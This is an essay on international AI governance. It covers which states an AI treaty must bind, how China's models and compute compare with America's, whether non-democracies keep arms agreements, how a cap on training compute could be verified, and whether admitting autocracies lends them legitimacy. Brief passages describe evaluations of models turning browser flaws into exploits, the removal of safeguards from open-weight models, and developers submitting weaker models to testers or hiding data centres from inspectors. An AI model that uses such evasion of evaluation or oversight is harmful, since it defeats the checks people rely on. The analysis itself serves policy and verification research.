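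An index that determined who could buy chips would also come under pressure. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021, investigators hired by the bank found that its leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition while the bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The bank abandoned the ranking. Much more money and power would depend on a ranking that determined access to frontier AI.

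China has failed such a test before. In the nineteenth century European states granted others full legal equality only if they met a "standard of civilisation" that Europeans had written. Suri quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who saw an "element of absurdity" in making states thousands of years old pass it. A democratic test is easier to defend, because it protects a country's own people and Western states can fail it too, but only if the strongest members accept the result when they fail. The United States could avoid failing by insisting on a test of elections alone. That test would leave out the separation of the executive from the legislature, which Kant used to distinguish a republic from a despotism.

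## How many states an AI regime must cover

A regime that turns states away can still make everyone safer if those states could not have caused much harm. Its success depends on coverage, meaning the share it binds of the states that could cause a serious AI danger. People who want universal membership often assume that every state could cause such a danger. Besides dangers that cross borders, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) points to a race to the bottom, in which states with loose rules gain an advantage that tempts others to loosen theirs.

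These are good reasons for international rules, but they do not show that every state must accept the rules. That conclusion also requires that any state left out could undo the work of all the others.

### The weakest-link problem

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, supplied the economic theory behind that claim. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it, is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes the smallest contribution decides how much everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. If x<sub>i</sub> is the care that state i takes with AI, and X is the safety of all n states, the weakest-link rule is

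X = min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

Under this rule, nine careful states and one careless one are no safer than ten careless ones.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies similar distinctions to states. The standard example of a weakest-link problem is smallpox, which could spread again from any country that still had it. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* notes that eradication needed the active cooperation of every country, and that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Some countries could not have eliminated the disease without foreign help, and the money was hard to raise even though the benefits were more than 400 times the cost. A weak link may therefore be a government that lacks the means to act, and threats will not provide those means.

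Hirshleifer also found that people contribute more under the weakest-link rule than under the usual one. Nobody can leave the work to others, because everyone loses if one person slackens. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule. This is encouraging for an agreement with China, because a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI could not rely on American caution to protect it.

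But the incentive works only if each state believes in the danger and expects the others to take care. If one link will stay weak whatever happens, strengthening the rest achieves nothing. AI also gives states a reason to be careless that the chain example lacks, because a state that skips safety tests may overtake its rivals. The AI case is closer to what Barrett calls mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

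Some protection does not depend on how many states the regime covers. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control advanced AI and publishes it, every developer can use it. Hirshleifer calls this the best-shot rule, under which the largest single contribution determines how much protection everyone gets. A coalition of democracies could provide such a method, but Hirshleifer expects too little effort under this rule because each party hopes another will do the work.

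### Dangers from frontier developers

Only the developers of the most capable systems could cause certain dangers, such as losing control of an AI that nobody else's systems can stop. Training such a system takes an enormous number of chips, which few countries have. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries combined. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's data on notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models.

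Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the US government can regulate some data centres abroad through their owners.

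A regime against the dangers of frontier AI therefore has to include the United States and China. A few other countries also matter because of what they supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and an AI regime could admit it under a similar arrangement.

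Countries through which chips pass also matter. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, but even at the low end, withholding chips from a country is an imperfect substitute for making it a member.

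If we add the other main suppliers and the countries building the largest data centres, the regime might need about a dozen members, far fewer than the 193 in the United Nations.

### How far Chinese models trail

China's models are closer to America's than its share of chips would suggest. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and the best Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

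Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. It did much less well in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

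Some reports describe the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller because a small difference in score can represent months of progress. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, models that anyone can download have trailed by an average of 8 points in 2026. Epoch equates this to four months and to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

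The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that downloadable models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide. But the difference between four months and ten matters little for deciding which states to cover, because either way China could have an equivalent of a dangerous American system within a year.

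Chinese companies have kept up partly by using their chips more efficiently. American agencies have accused six of them of training on the output of American models, though analysts interviewed for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only reason they had kept up. If the accusation is true, limits on American developers would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. China would still need to be in the regime, because its companies could keep advancing without American models to learn from, though more slowly.

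### Dangers that spread

A danger that starts with a few developers may spread to others. Most of the best Chinese models, like Kimi K3, have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can then remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. AISI found the best open models of mid-2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a similar figure of six to seven months.

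Running these models is also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a small criminal group in almost any country could afford.

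Training costs fall as well, because developers learn to get more from the same computation. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 less than two years earlier, but R1 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. A rule that applied only to training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have covered GPT-4 but not the more capable R1. A regime with a fixed threshold therefore covers less each year, even if no member leaves.

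The frontier also advances, so the number of countries at the frontier can stay small even as many more reach any given level below it. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. How much this matters depends on whether defences improve too. Software companies can use newer AI to find and repair the flaws that an older model would exploit. An old model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous for longer, because people's vulnerability to disease is harder to fix than software.

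To address these dangers, a regime needs different states at different stages. Before a company publishes a model, its government can block the release, so the regime needs the few countries whose companies train strong open models, above all China. After publication, someone could misuse the model from almost anywhere, so the regime needs police and regulators in as many countries as possible. Some of these countries will need money and training, as some did in the campaign against smallpox. Most governments should find policing misuse easier to accept than a cap on training, since catching criminals does not require them to give up a weapon or an industry.

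### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how much a few missing states matter. Suppose ten states can build AI capable of causing a disaster. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year if it is outside the regime, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it is inside.

To find the total risk, we first work out the chance that every state avoids a disaster. With no regime, each state has a 99 per cent chance of doing so, and 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.904. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 9.6 per cent. The other cases work the same way:

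| Case | States outside | States inside | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 10 at 1% | none | 9.6% |
| Eight members | 2 at 1% | 8 at 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Ten members | none | 10 at 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Eight members, and the outsiders race | 2 at 5% | 8 at 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Ten members with weaker rules | none | 10 at 0.3% | 3.0% |

Covering eight states removes most of the risk, so a partial regime is well worth having. The two states outside it account for about 70 per cent of the remaining risk, and including them on the same terms would cut the total from 2.8 to 1.0 per cent.

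Excluding states becomes dangerous if it makes them race. The regime does more harm than good once each outsider's risk rises above about 4.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the world is slightly worse off than with no regime, even though eight states have become ten times safer. This threshold quantifies Hurrell's worry about federations that leave rivals outside.

The comparison assumes that the regime causes the race. If the two states would have raced anyway, the risk without a regime would have been about 16.7 per cent, and the eight members would have reduced it to 10.5 per cent. The real case is hard to classify. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them, and no coalition excluding China had yet agreed on limits. Exclusion therefore did not start the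 race, but China's anger at Amodei's essay suggests that exclusion would make it worse.

The last row addresses the objection that wide membership dilutes the rules. If admitting the last two states triples every member's risk to 0.3 per cent, the total risk is 3.0 per cent, slightly higher than with eight strict members and two outsiders who do not race. Universal membership is safer if each member's risk is below about 0.28 per cent. Weak rules for everyone are much safer than strict rules for eight if the other two respond by racing.

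The calculation assumes that a disaster in one state does not change the chance of a disaster in another. But several states might copy the same faulty training method and fail together. In the extreme case, the more careful states would have disasters only in years when the least careful state did too, so the total risk would equal that of the least careful state. It would be 1 per cent with either no members or eight, and 0.1 per cent with ten. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which partial coverage achieves nothing. A partial regime is worth more when the risks are more independent.

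The example also gives every state the same risk, which is plainly false for AI. With 72 per cent of the computing power, the United States probably adds more to the total risk than most of the other states put together, so leaving it out would leave far more risk uncovered than leaving out an average state.

### What this means for the membership proposals

To cover the dangers of frontier AI well, a regime must bind the states that can develop it and their main suppliers. It can do this without admitting every state, but it must admit China.

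If a coalition of democracies defined democracy strictly and admitted only the states V-Dem classes as liberal democracies, it would leave out about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because that category currently excludes both the United States and China. A looser definition would admit the United States but still exclude China. The coalition could then reduce the danger a good deal by restraining its own members, as the eight states do in the example. To cover China as well, it would need the separate agreement that Amodei's later essays allow for, and it would have to offer terms that do not drive China to race.

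Universal membership would include every dangerous state, provided the United States and China joined. Most other members would add nothing to the regime's coverage of frontier AI, and requiring their consent could delay a cap on training. Their claim to be heard rests on fairness rather than on how much danger they pose. The case for universal membership is strongest for open models and other dangers that spread, because there wide membership also makes people safer.

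A layered regime can have different member states for different dangers. Suppose the eight states in the example keep their strict rules and the other two accept only the weaker ones, with a risk of 0.3 per cent each. The total risk is then about 1.4 per cent, much lower than if the two were excluded or the rules were weakened for everyone. The eight would have to tolerate rivals with looser limits, which they may refuse to do if their own limits slow them down. The group that caps frontier training would also need to include China, so its members could not be chosen for being democracies.

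Kant's argument from unavoidable contact supports a similar division. In 1795 it applied mostly to neighbours, but a state that can train a dangerous AI has unavoidable contact with every other state, however distant. As training becomes cheaper, more states will be in that position, so the regime would need to include more of them over time.

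## Whether non-democratic governments keep such agreements

A cap on frontier training has to bind China, but it protects other states only if the Chinese government obeys it. If China signed and then secretly trained forbidden systems, the members that kept their word would fall behind without knowing they needed to respond. Supporters of the republics-only reading say that a league that cannot use force can trust only governments whose citizens restrain them. Hoesch doubts that Kant believed this, but it could still be true.

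Kant thinks every state must keep its promises, whatever its constitution. In an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he imagines a ruler who has promised to help another state and wants to be released because his own state's welfare is at stake. The ruler argues that as sovereign he answers to nobody, and that as his state's highest official he must put the state first. Kant replies that if the ruler announced this principle, other states would avoid him or unite against him. A ruler who plans to break his word therefore has to hide the plan, which is easier under some kinds of government than others.

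### Why democracies might be easier to trust

As advocates of a democratic coalition argue, an open society makes cheating harder to hide, sometimes even in secret military work. On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and, in Nevada, a small germ factory. The government said this work was defensive and therefore legal under the treaty banning biological weapons. Because of the report, other countries knew about the work and could dispute that claim.

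Democratic leaders also suffer more political damage at home than other leaders when they break a treaty, according to *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017). The paper's evidence on environmental agreements suggests that leaders who foresee this are less likely to join legally binding treaties. So if democracies have a better record of compliance, this may be partly because they avoid treaties they would find hard to keep.

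Voters in a democracy can replace a government that made a promise with one that campaigned against it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under President Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades expects to still be there when other states retaliate. That gives him a reason to keep a bargain that serves him, but no court or legislature can make him keep it if it stops serving him.

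### What studies of compliance have found

Earlier research on Kant's three sources of peace had found fairly consistent effects for democracy and trade but weaker ones for international organisations. In *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, Pevehouse and Russett (2006) suspected that an organisation's effect depended on its members, and expected those made up largely of democracies to be better at settling disputes, making promises credible and accustoming members to peaceful behaviour. After controlling for trade, power and each state's own form of government, they found that members of these organisations were far more likely to have peaceful relations with one another, and that the effect extended to members that were not democracies.

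This is encouraging for a regime with a democratic core and a wider membership. However, the peaceful autocracies may have been peaceful before they joined. *Screening out Risk*, which matched states with organisations from 1951 to 2000, found that states posing greater security risks were less likely to be members. Organisations with strong institutions or a security mandate were especially selective. Pevehouse and Russett also measured conflict rather than compliance, and a state can break a treaty while staying at peace.

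Research on military alliances comes closer to the question, because an ally makes a specific promise. Scholars generally consider democracies the more reliable allies, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) challenged this view. Earlier researchers had pointed out that democracies' alliances last longer, but an alliance can last for decades without being tested. Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether states fought alongside allies who were at war, and found that democracies were less likely to do so. One explanation is that the majority that signs an alliance may have lost power by the time an ally needs help.

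The result depends heavily on what counts as a broken promise. In an early count, Alan Sabrosky found that states fought beside their allies in only 27 per cent of cases. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues checked what each treaty required and found that states had kept their promises about 75 per cent of the time. Many of the states that stayed out of a war had never promised to fight in it. Using this method, Leeds later found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their promises. Her method is better suited to judging compliance, so the alliance evidence somewhat favours democracies.

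Chyzh (2014) divided autocracies by how they are governed and found that most seemed to have constraints that made their commitments credible, as democracies do. The exception was "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. If a party's senior members can remove the leader, they may be able to hold him to a treaty they value. This is less reassuring about China today than it would have been under Hu Jintao, who handed over power after two terms, because Xi Jinping no longer faces a term limit or an obvious rival.

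Democracies also vary widely in how well they keep world trade rules, and *Democratic differences* (Rickard 2010) attributes this to their electoral systems. A politician who needs to win a single district has more reason to give its industries a forbidden subsidy than one who needs votes from the whole country. Beth Simmons found that compliance with a monetary rule was associated with the rule of law but not with democracy. If this holds more generally, courts may matter more than elections, which would fit Kant's definition of a republic better than it fits a modern test of democracy.

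In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid plans a survey experiment that would present hypothetical treaties to 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. He expects officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, especially where a treaty demands political reform. He expects a smaller difference for technical agreements that respect states' autonomy. A limit on computation would be closer to these technical agreements, provided it came without Amodei's standards for domestic government.

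None of these studies supports the claim that only republics keep their agreements. But most of the promises they examined were easy to check. Everyone can see whether an ally has sent troops, whereas a government could train a forbidden AI system without anyone outside the project noticing. Arms control agreements are closer precedents.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

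The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and finished destroying its stocks by 1973. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

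In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. An American team led by Matthew Meselson could not interview families in the city until 1992. The team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

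Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and agreed to let American and British experts visit Russian sites. The experts saw some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

The best historical evidence for trusting only republics is that a democracy and a one-party state signed the same treaty, which had no inspections, and only the democracy kept it. The one-party state also hid its violation for about fifteen years, even though tens of thousands of people shared the secret. That would have been much harder in a country where employees could go to a newspaper.

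The lack of inspections harmed the honest side too, because the United States could not prove that it had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme until he toured their old sites in December 1991. Even so, in 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system that negotiators had drafted for the convention, which still has no inspectors. The Bush administration argued that the system would miss cheaters while exposing American companies' secrets and defence research.

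### The INF Treaty

The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Each side let the other's inspectors watch as it burned, crushed or blew up the missiles. Inspectors could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first, and stayed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. The American team was stationed at Votkinsk, about a thousand kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviet team in Utah.

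The treaty still left a way to cheat. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, a long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20 so closely that an SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25 container. Inspectors therefore used a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons coming from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents this method as a model of good verification because it measured something physical and disrupted the missile base very little.

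The treaty worked for more than a decade, so a closed state can keep an agreement on weapons it cares about. The Soviet Union did not become a republic between the two treaties. Gorbachev probably accepted inspections because he was a different kind of leader from Brezhnev, but the inspections meant that Reagan did not have to rely on Gorbachev's character.

The right to inspect ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the charge and said American missile-defence launchers in Romania breached the treaty. The Trump administration gave six months' notice, left the treaty in August 2019, and tested a missile of the banned type sixteen days later.

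The end of inspections only partly explains why the treaty failed. The inspections covered sites for the old missiles, so inspectors might have missed a new one. The United States also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of the kind of missile that the United States and Russia had given up. The treaty had been well verified, but it became hard to sustain once a country outside it could gain from it.

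### When a democracy walks away

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year before it began to exceed them.

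Iran, a theocracy, kept to the nuclear deal longer than the United States, a democracy. Iran had hidden nuclear sites in the past, so it may have complied more because of inspections than out of good faith. But inspections could not have prevented the American withdrawal, which came after voters elected a president who opposed the deal.

These cases suggest that democracies are more likely to leave an agreement openly, and closed states to cheat in secret. Open withdrawal is less dangerous because the other members know they are no longer protected. Kant's league lets members leave whenever they like. Still, six months' notice is nearly as long as the average gap between the best American and Chinese models, so a country that prepared before giving notice could gain a large advantage. China has as much reason to ask for protection against American withdrawal as the United States has against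 Chinese cheating.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

States can share some information without trusting each other, as a Tsinghua University researcher says of the proposed US–China channel for reporting incidents in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A cap on training demands much more, because each side gives up something valuable and has to know that the other has too.

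In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide checking compliance into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that declared data centres do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to declared data centres, and that nobody has hidden existing chips.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

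Existing chips are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are attributed only to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Even when researchers know who owns a chip, they don't always know where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for several very large secret projects.

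Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. One automatic classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts of power, and missed every smaller one. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with a rough calculation of how quickly a hidden cluster could break a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. It assumes that each chip is an Nvidia H100 and performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, so that

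time in seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

| Chips | Power | What a satellite would see | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling towers for a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

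A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the cap within a month. A cap a hundred times higher would be much easier to enforce, since 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it, but it would also permit much more capable systems. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that a government could hide a data centre with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Checking what a declared data centre does

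After inspectors find a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors on site continuously, and compare this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government meat inspector present. Any chips whose activity the inspectors could not establish would be switched off.

A developer could prove its honesty by letting inspectors repeat part of its work. It would save its code, its data and copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspectors would then choose a stretch of training at random, run it again on computers that both sides trust, and check that they get the same model. Power meters would show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips have done, because a developer could otherwise declare a permitted project truthfully and run a forbidden one beside it.

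Inspections of this kind have to protect trade and military secrets. One approach, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record the traffic between a cluster and the outside world and use it later to check the developer's claims. This avoids having to trust the chips inside. Existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from falsifying their records, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026).

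Visits to declared data centres could begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable with current technology, though inspections need many staff and cannot watch everything all the time. The more precise methods barely exist outside laboratories. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, on a single rack of chips, of a method that checks work by repeating it. Amodo builds such equipment and so has an interest in promoting it. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its devices and publish the results, including failures.

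*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, estimates that precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it predicts much greater political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

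Inspectors also have no equivalent of the neutron detector for AI. They might learn exactly how much computation a company used and still not know whether the resulting model is dangerous. MIRI warns that a developer could submit a weaker model for testing, and that even without such cheating, tests lag behind what the newest models can do. This is a good reason to begin with limits on computation, which inspectors can measure, even though a fixed limit covers less each year.

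### Whether closed societies are harder to inspect

Checks that depend on people are likely to work less well in a closed society. Baker and colleagues still consider whistleblower programmes one of the most readily available methods. They propose that a country regularly send relevant employees to a building that foreign inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Whistleblowers could receive money or asylum.

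Frontier projects have employed enough people to make whistleblowing promising. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, was far larger and still hid its weapons work for years, and a Chinese engineer who considered reporting a violation would have to think about what might happen to relatives at home. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use a small, loyal and closely watched team. As AI takes over more of the research, such a team could do more, and fewer people in any country would be in a position to report a violation.

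Satellites can monitor a country without its permission, but aerial inspections and access to electricity records require its consent. Tracking new chips would require access to factories in both China and Taiwan, and would miss the chips already smuggled into China. China could therefore cheat most easily in its first declaration of existing stocks, just as a state could have hidden missiles before the first INF inspections.

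Open societies can resist inspectors too. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds. The US government would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese officials to a classified data centre. In 1987 American negotiators retreated from their demand for inspections "anywhere, anytime" once the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept it.

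China's form of government is therefore a reason to demand more inspection, especially of its existing chips, but not to assume that it would break any agreement. An agreement could begin with a cap so high that breaking it would require a large data centre, and lower the cap only as inspectors became able to find smaller ones. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Baker and colleagues suggest that members could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do; the United States would have to accept that rule as well.

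## Whether membership strengthens repressive governments

Even if the Chinese government fully complied with an AI agreement, the agreement could still harm the Chinese people, who cannot remove their government. The government may have no right to consent for them. Membership could also make it look more respectable than it is, and the technology it gains as a member could help it monitor and silence them. These worries are separate, because a dictator might have no right to sign for his people and yet gain neither prestige nor useful technology by signing.

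### What gives an international institution the right to rule

Tesón holds that an unrepresentative government cannot bind its people. If so, it is hard to see how the signatures of such governments could make an AI regime legitimate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) agree that such signatures cannot confer legitimacy, but they do not conclude that these governments must be excluded from membership.

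By legitimacy they mean the right to rule. An institution's officials must be justified in making rules and attaching costs to breaking them. Those under the rules must also have a reason to comply that does not depend on liking each rule, as someone has who joins a club and accepts its rules. Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy:

- **The consent of states.** Many governments violate their own people's rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent might protect weak states from strong ones, but it would give tyrannies a veto. Weak states are usually safer from powerful ones inside an institution than outside it anyway.
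- **The consent of democratic states.** This is better but not enough. A poor democracy that would lose its trade by staying out hardly joins freely. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens and not to the foreigners whom the rules affect.
- **Worldwide democracy.** No global public or political structure exists that could control such institutions.

Their own standard is that an institution is presumptively illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. It must also not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. It must provide benefits that states could not get without it, and its conduct must roughly match its stated aims and procedures. Since outsiders can rarely check all this, it must publish information and justify its decisions so that independent groups can challenge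 its rules and even its goals. An institution that fails one of these conditions may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

By this standard, an AI regime could admit China without losing its right to rule, provided that democracies kept consenting and the regime did not help members violate rights. Other states could then rely on China's signed promise, though its signature would add nothing to the regime's moral authority. A coalition of democracies would have the consent that Buchanan and Keohane require, but it would still have obligations to people outside it. Either regime would struggle to be open, because inspectors would handle military and trade secrets. In China, few independent groups could challenge what the AI regime did publish.

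### Promising restraint without a right to obedience

For the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in that person's life. In 2010 he argued that a state represents its people only if they share control over what it does, and that only a representative state can validly object to domination by other states. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes the second claim, arguing that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people. That seems right at least for an invasion, which takes away whatever chance the people had of changing their government themselves.

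Even if Pettit is right, an unrepresentative government may validly promise restraint. Suppose a man seizes a house and promises the neighbours not to light fires in the garden. He has no right to sell the house or give orders to the family he has locked inside, but the neighbours can hold him to his promise, and the family loses nothing if they do. In the same way, a government with no right to its people's obedience can promise not to train dangerous AI in its own laboratories.

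A cap on training is harder to justify when it applies to private companies, because the government must then demand their obedience. A researcher in Shenzhen could say that rulers she never chose have no right to forbid her work. But she has a duty not to expose others to grave danger, whoever governs her, just as people in a dictatorship have good reason to obey its law against murder. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds like these, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. These grounds support only rules that actually reduce the danger, so they would not justify banning a model because it will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, even if the government calls the ban a treaty obligation.

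A promise may also outlast the ruler who made it. Some lawyers hold that a people need not repay "odious" debts, which a despot took on for his own purposes. By the same reasoning, a democratic government that replaced a despot should keep limits that protect its people and their neighbours, but could renegotiate terms that gave away its people's money or data. Kant expected the members of his league to renew it from time to time, and regular renewal would give such a government a chance to renegotiate.

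### The standing that membership confers

A government that joins an international organisation gets a vote, public recognition and sometimes the chair. Libya, then ruled by Gaddafi, chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2003. Members like this damaged the commission's credibility so much that the UN replaced it with a Human Rights Council in 2006. The new council has had similar trouble. In October 2022 its members, including China, voted 19 to 17 not to debate the UN human rights office's findings on Xinjiang.

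*Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown* describes how authoritarian members can steer such bodies towards some abuses and away from others. Authoritarian members can also vouch for each other. In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, Cottiero and Haggard (2022) examined 29 regional organisations whose members were, on average, consistently authoritarian. Twenty of them had sent observers to members' elections, which can make a rigged vote look genuine.

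How much standing a government gains from membership depends on what membership implies about it. North Korea has belonged to the Universal Postal Union since 1974, and nobody takes this as approval of its rulers. A seat on a human rights council does suggest that a state treats people well. An AI regime open to every state would be more like the postal union. A coalition with standards for domestic government would give its members more standing, so it would do more harm if it relaxed those standards to admit a friendly monarchy. This worry therefore counts more against careless admission to a selective coalition than against open membership. Leaders would still use a signing ceremony for publicity at home, but the regime could limit this by leaving most of its meetings to officials.

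### Organisations that protect autocrats

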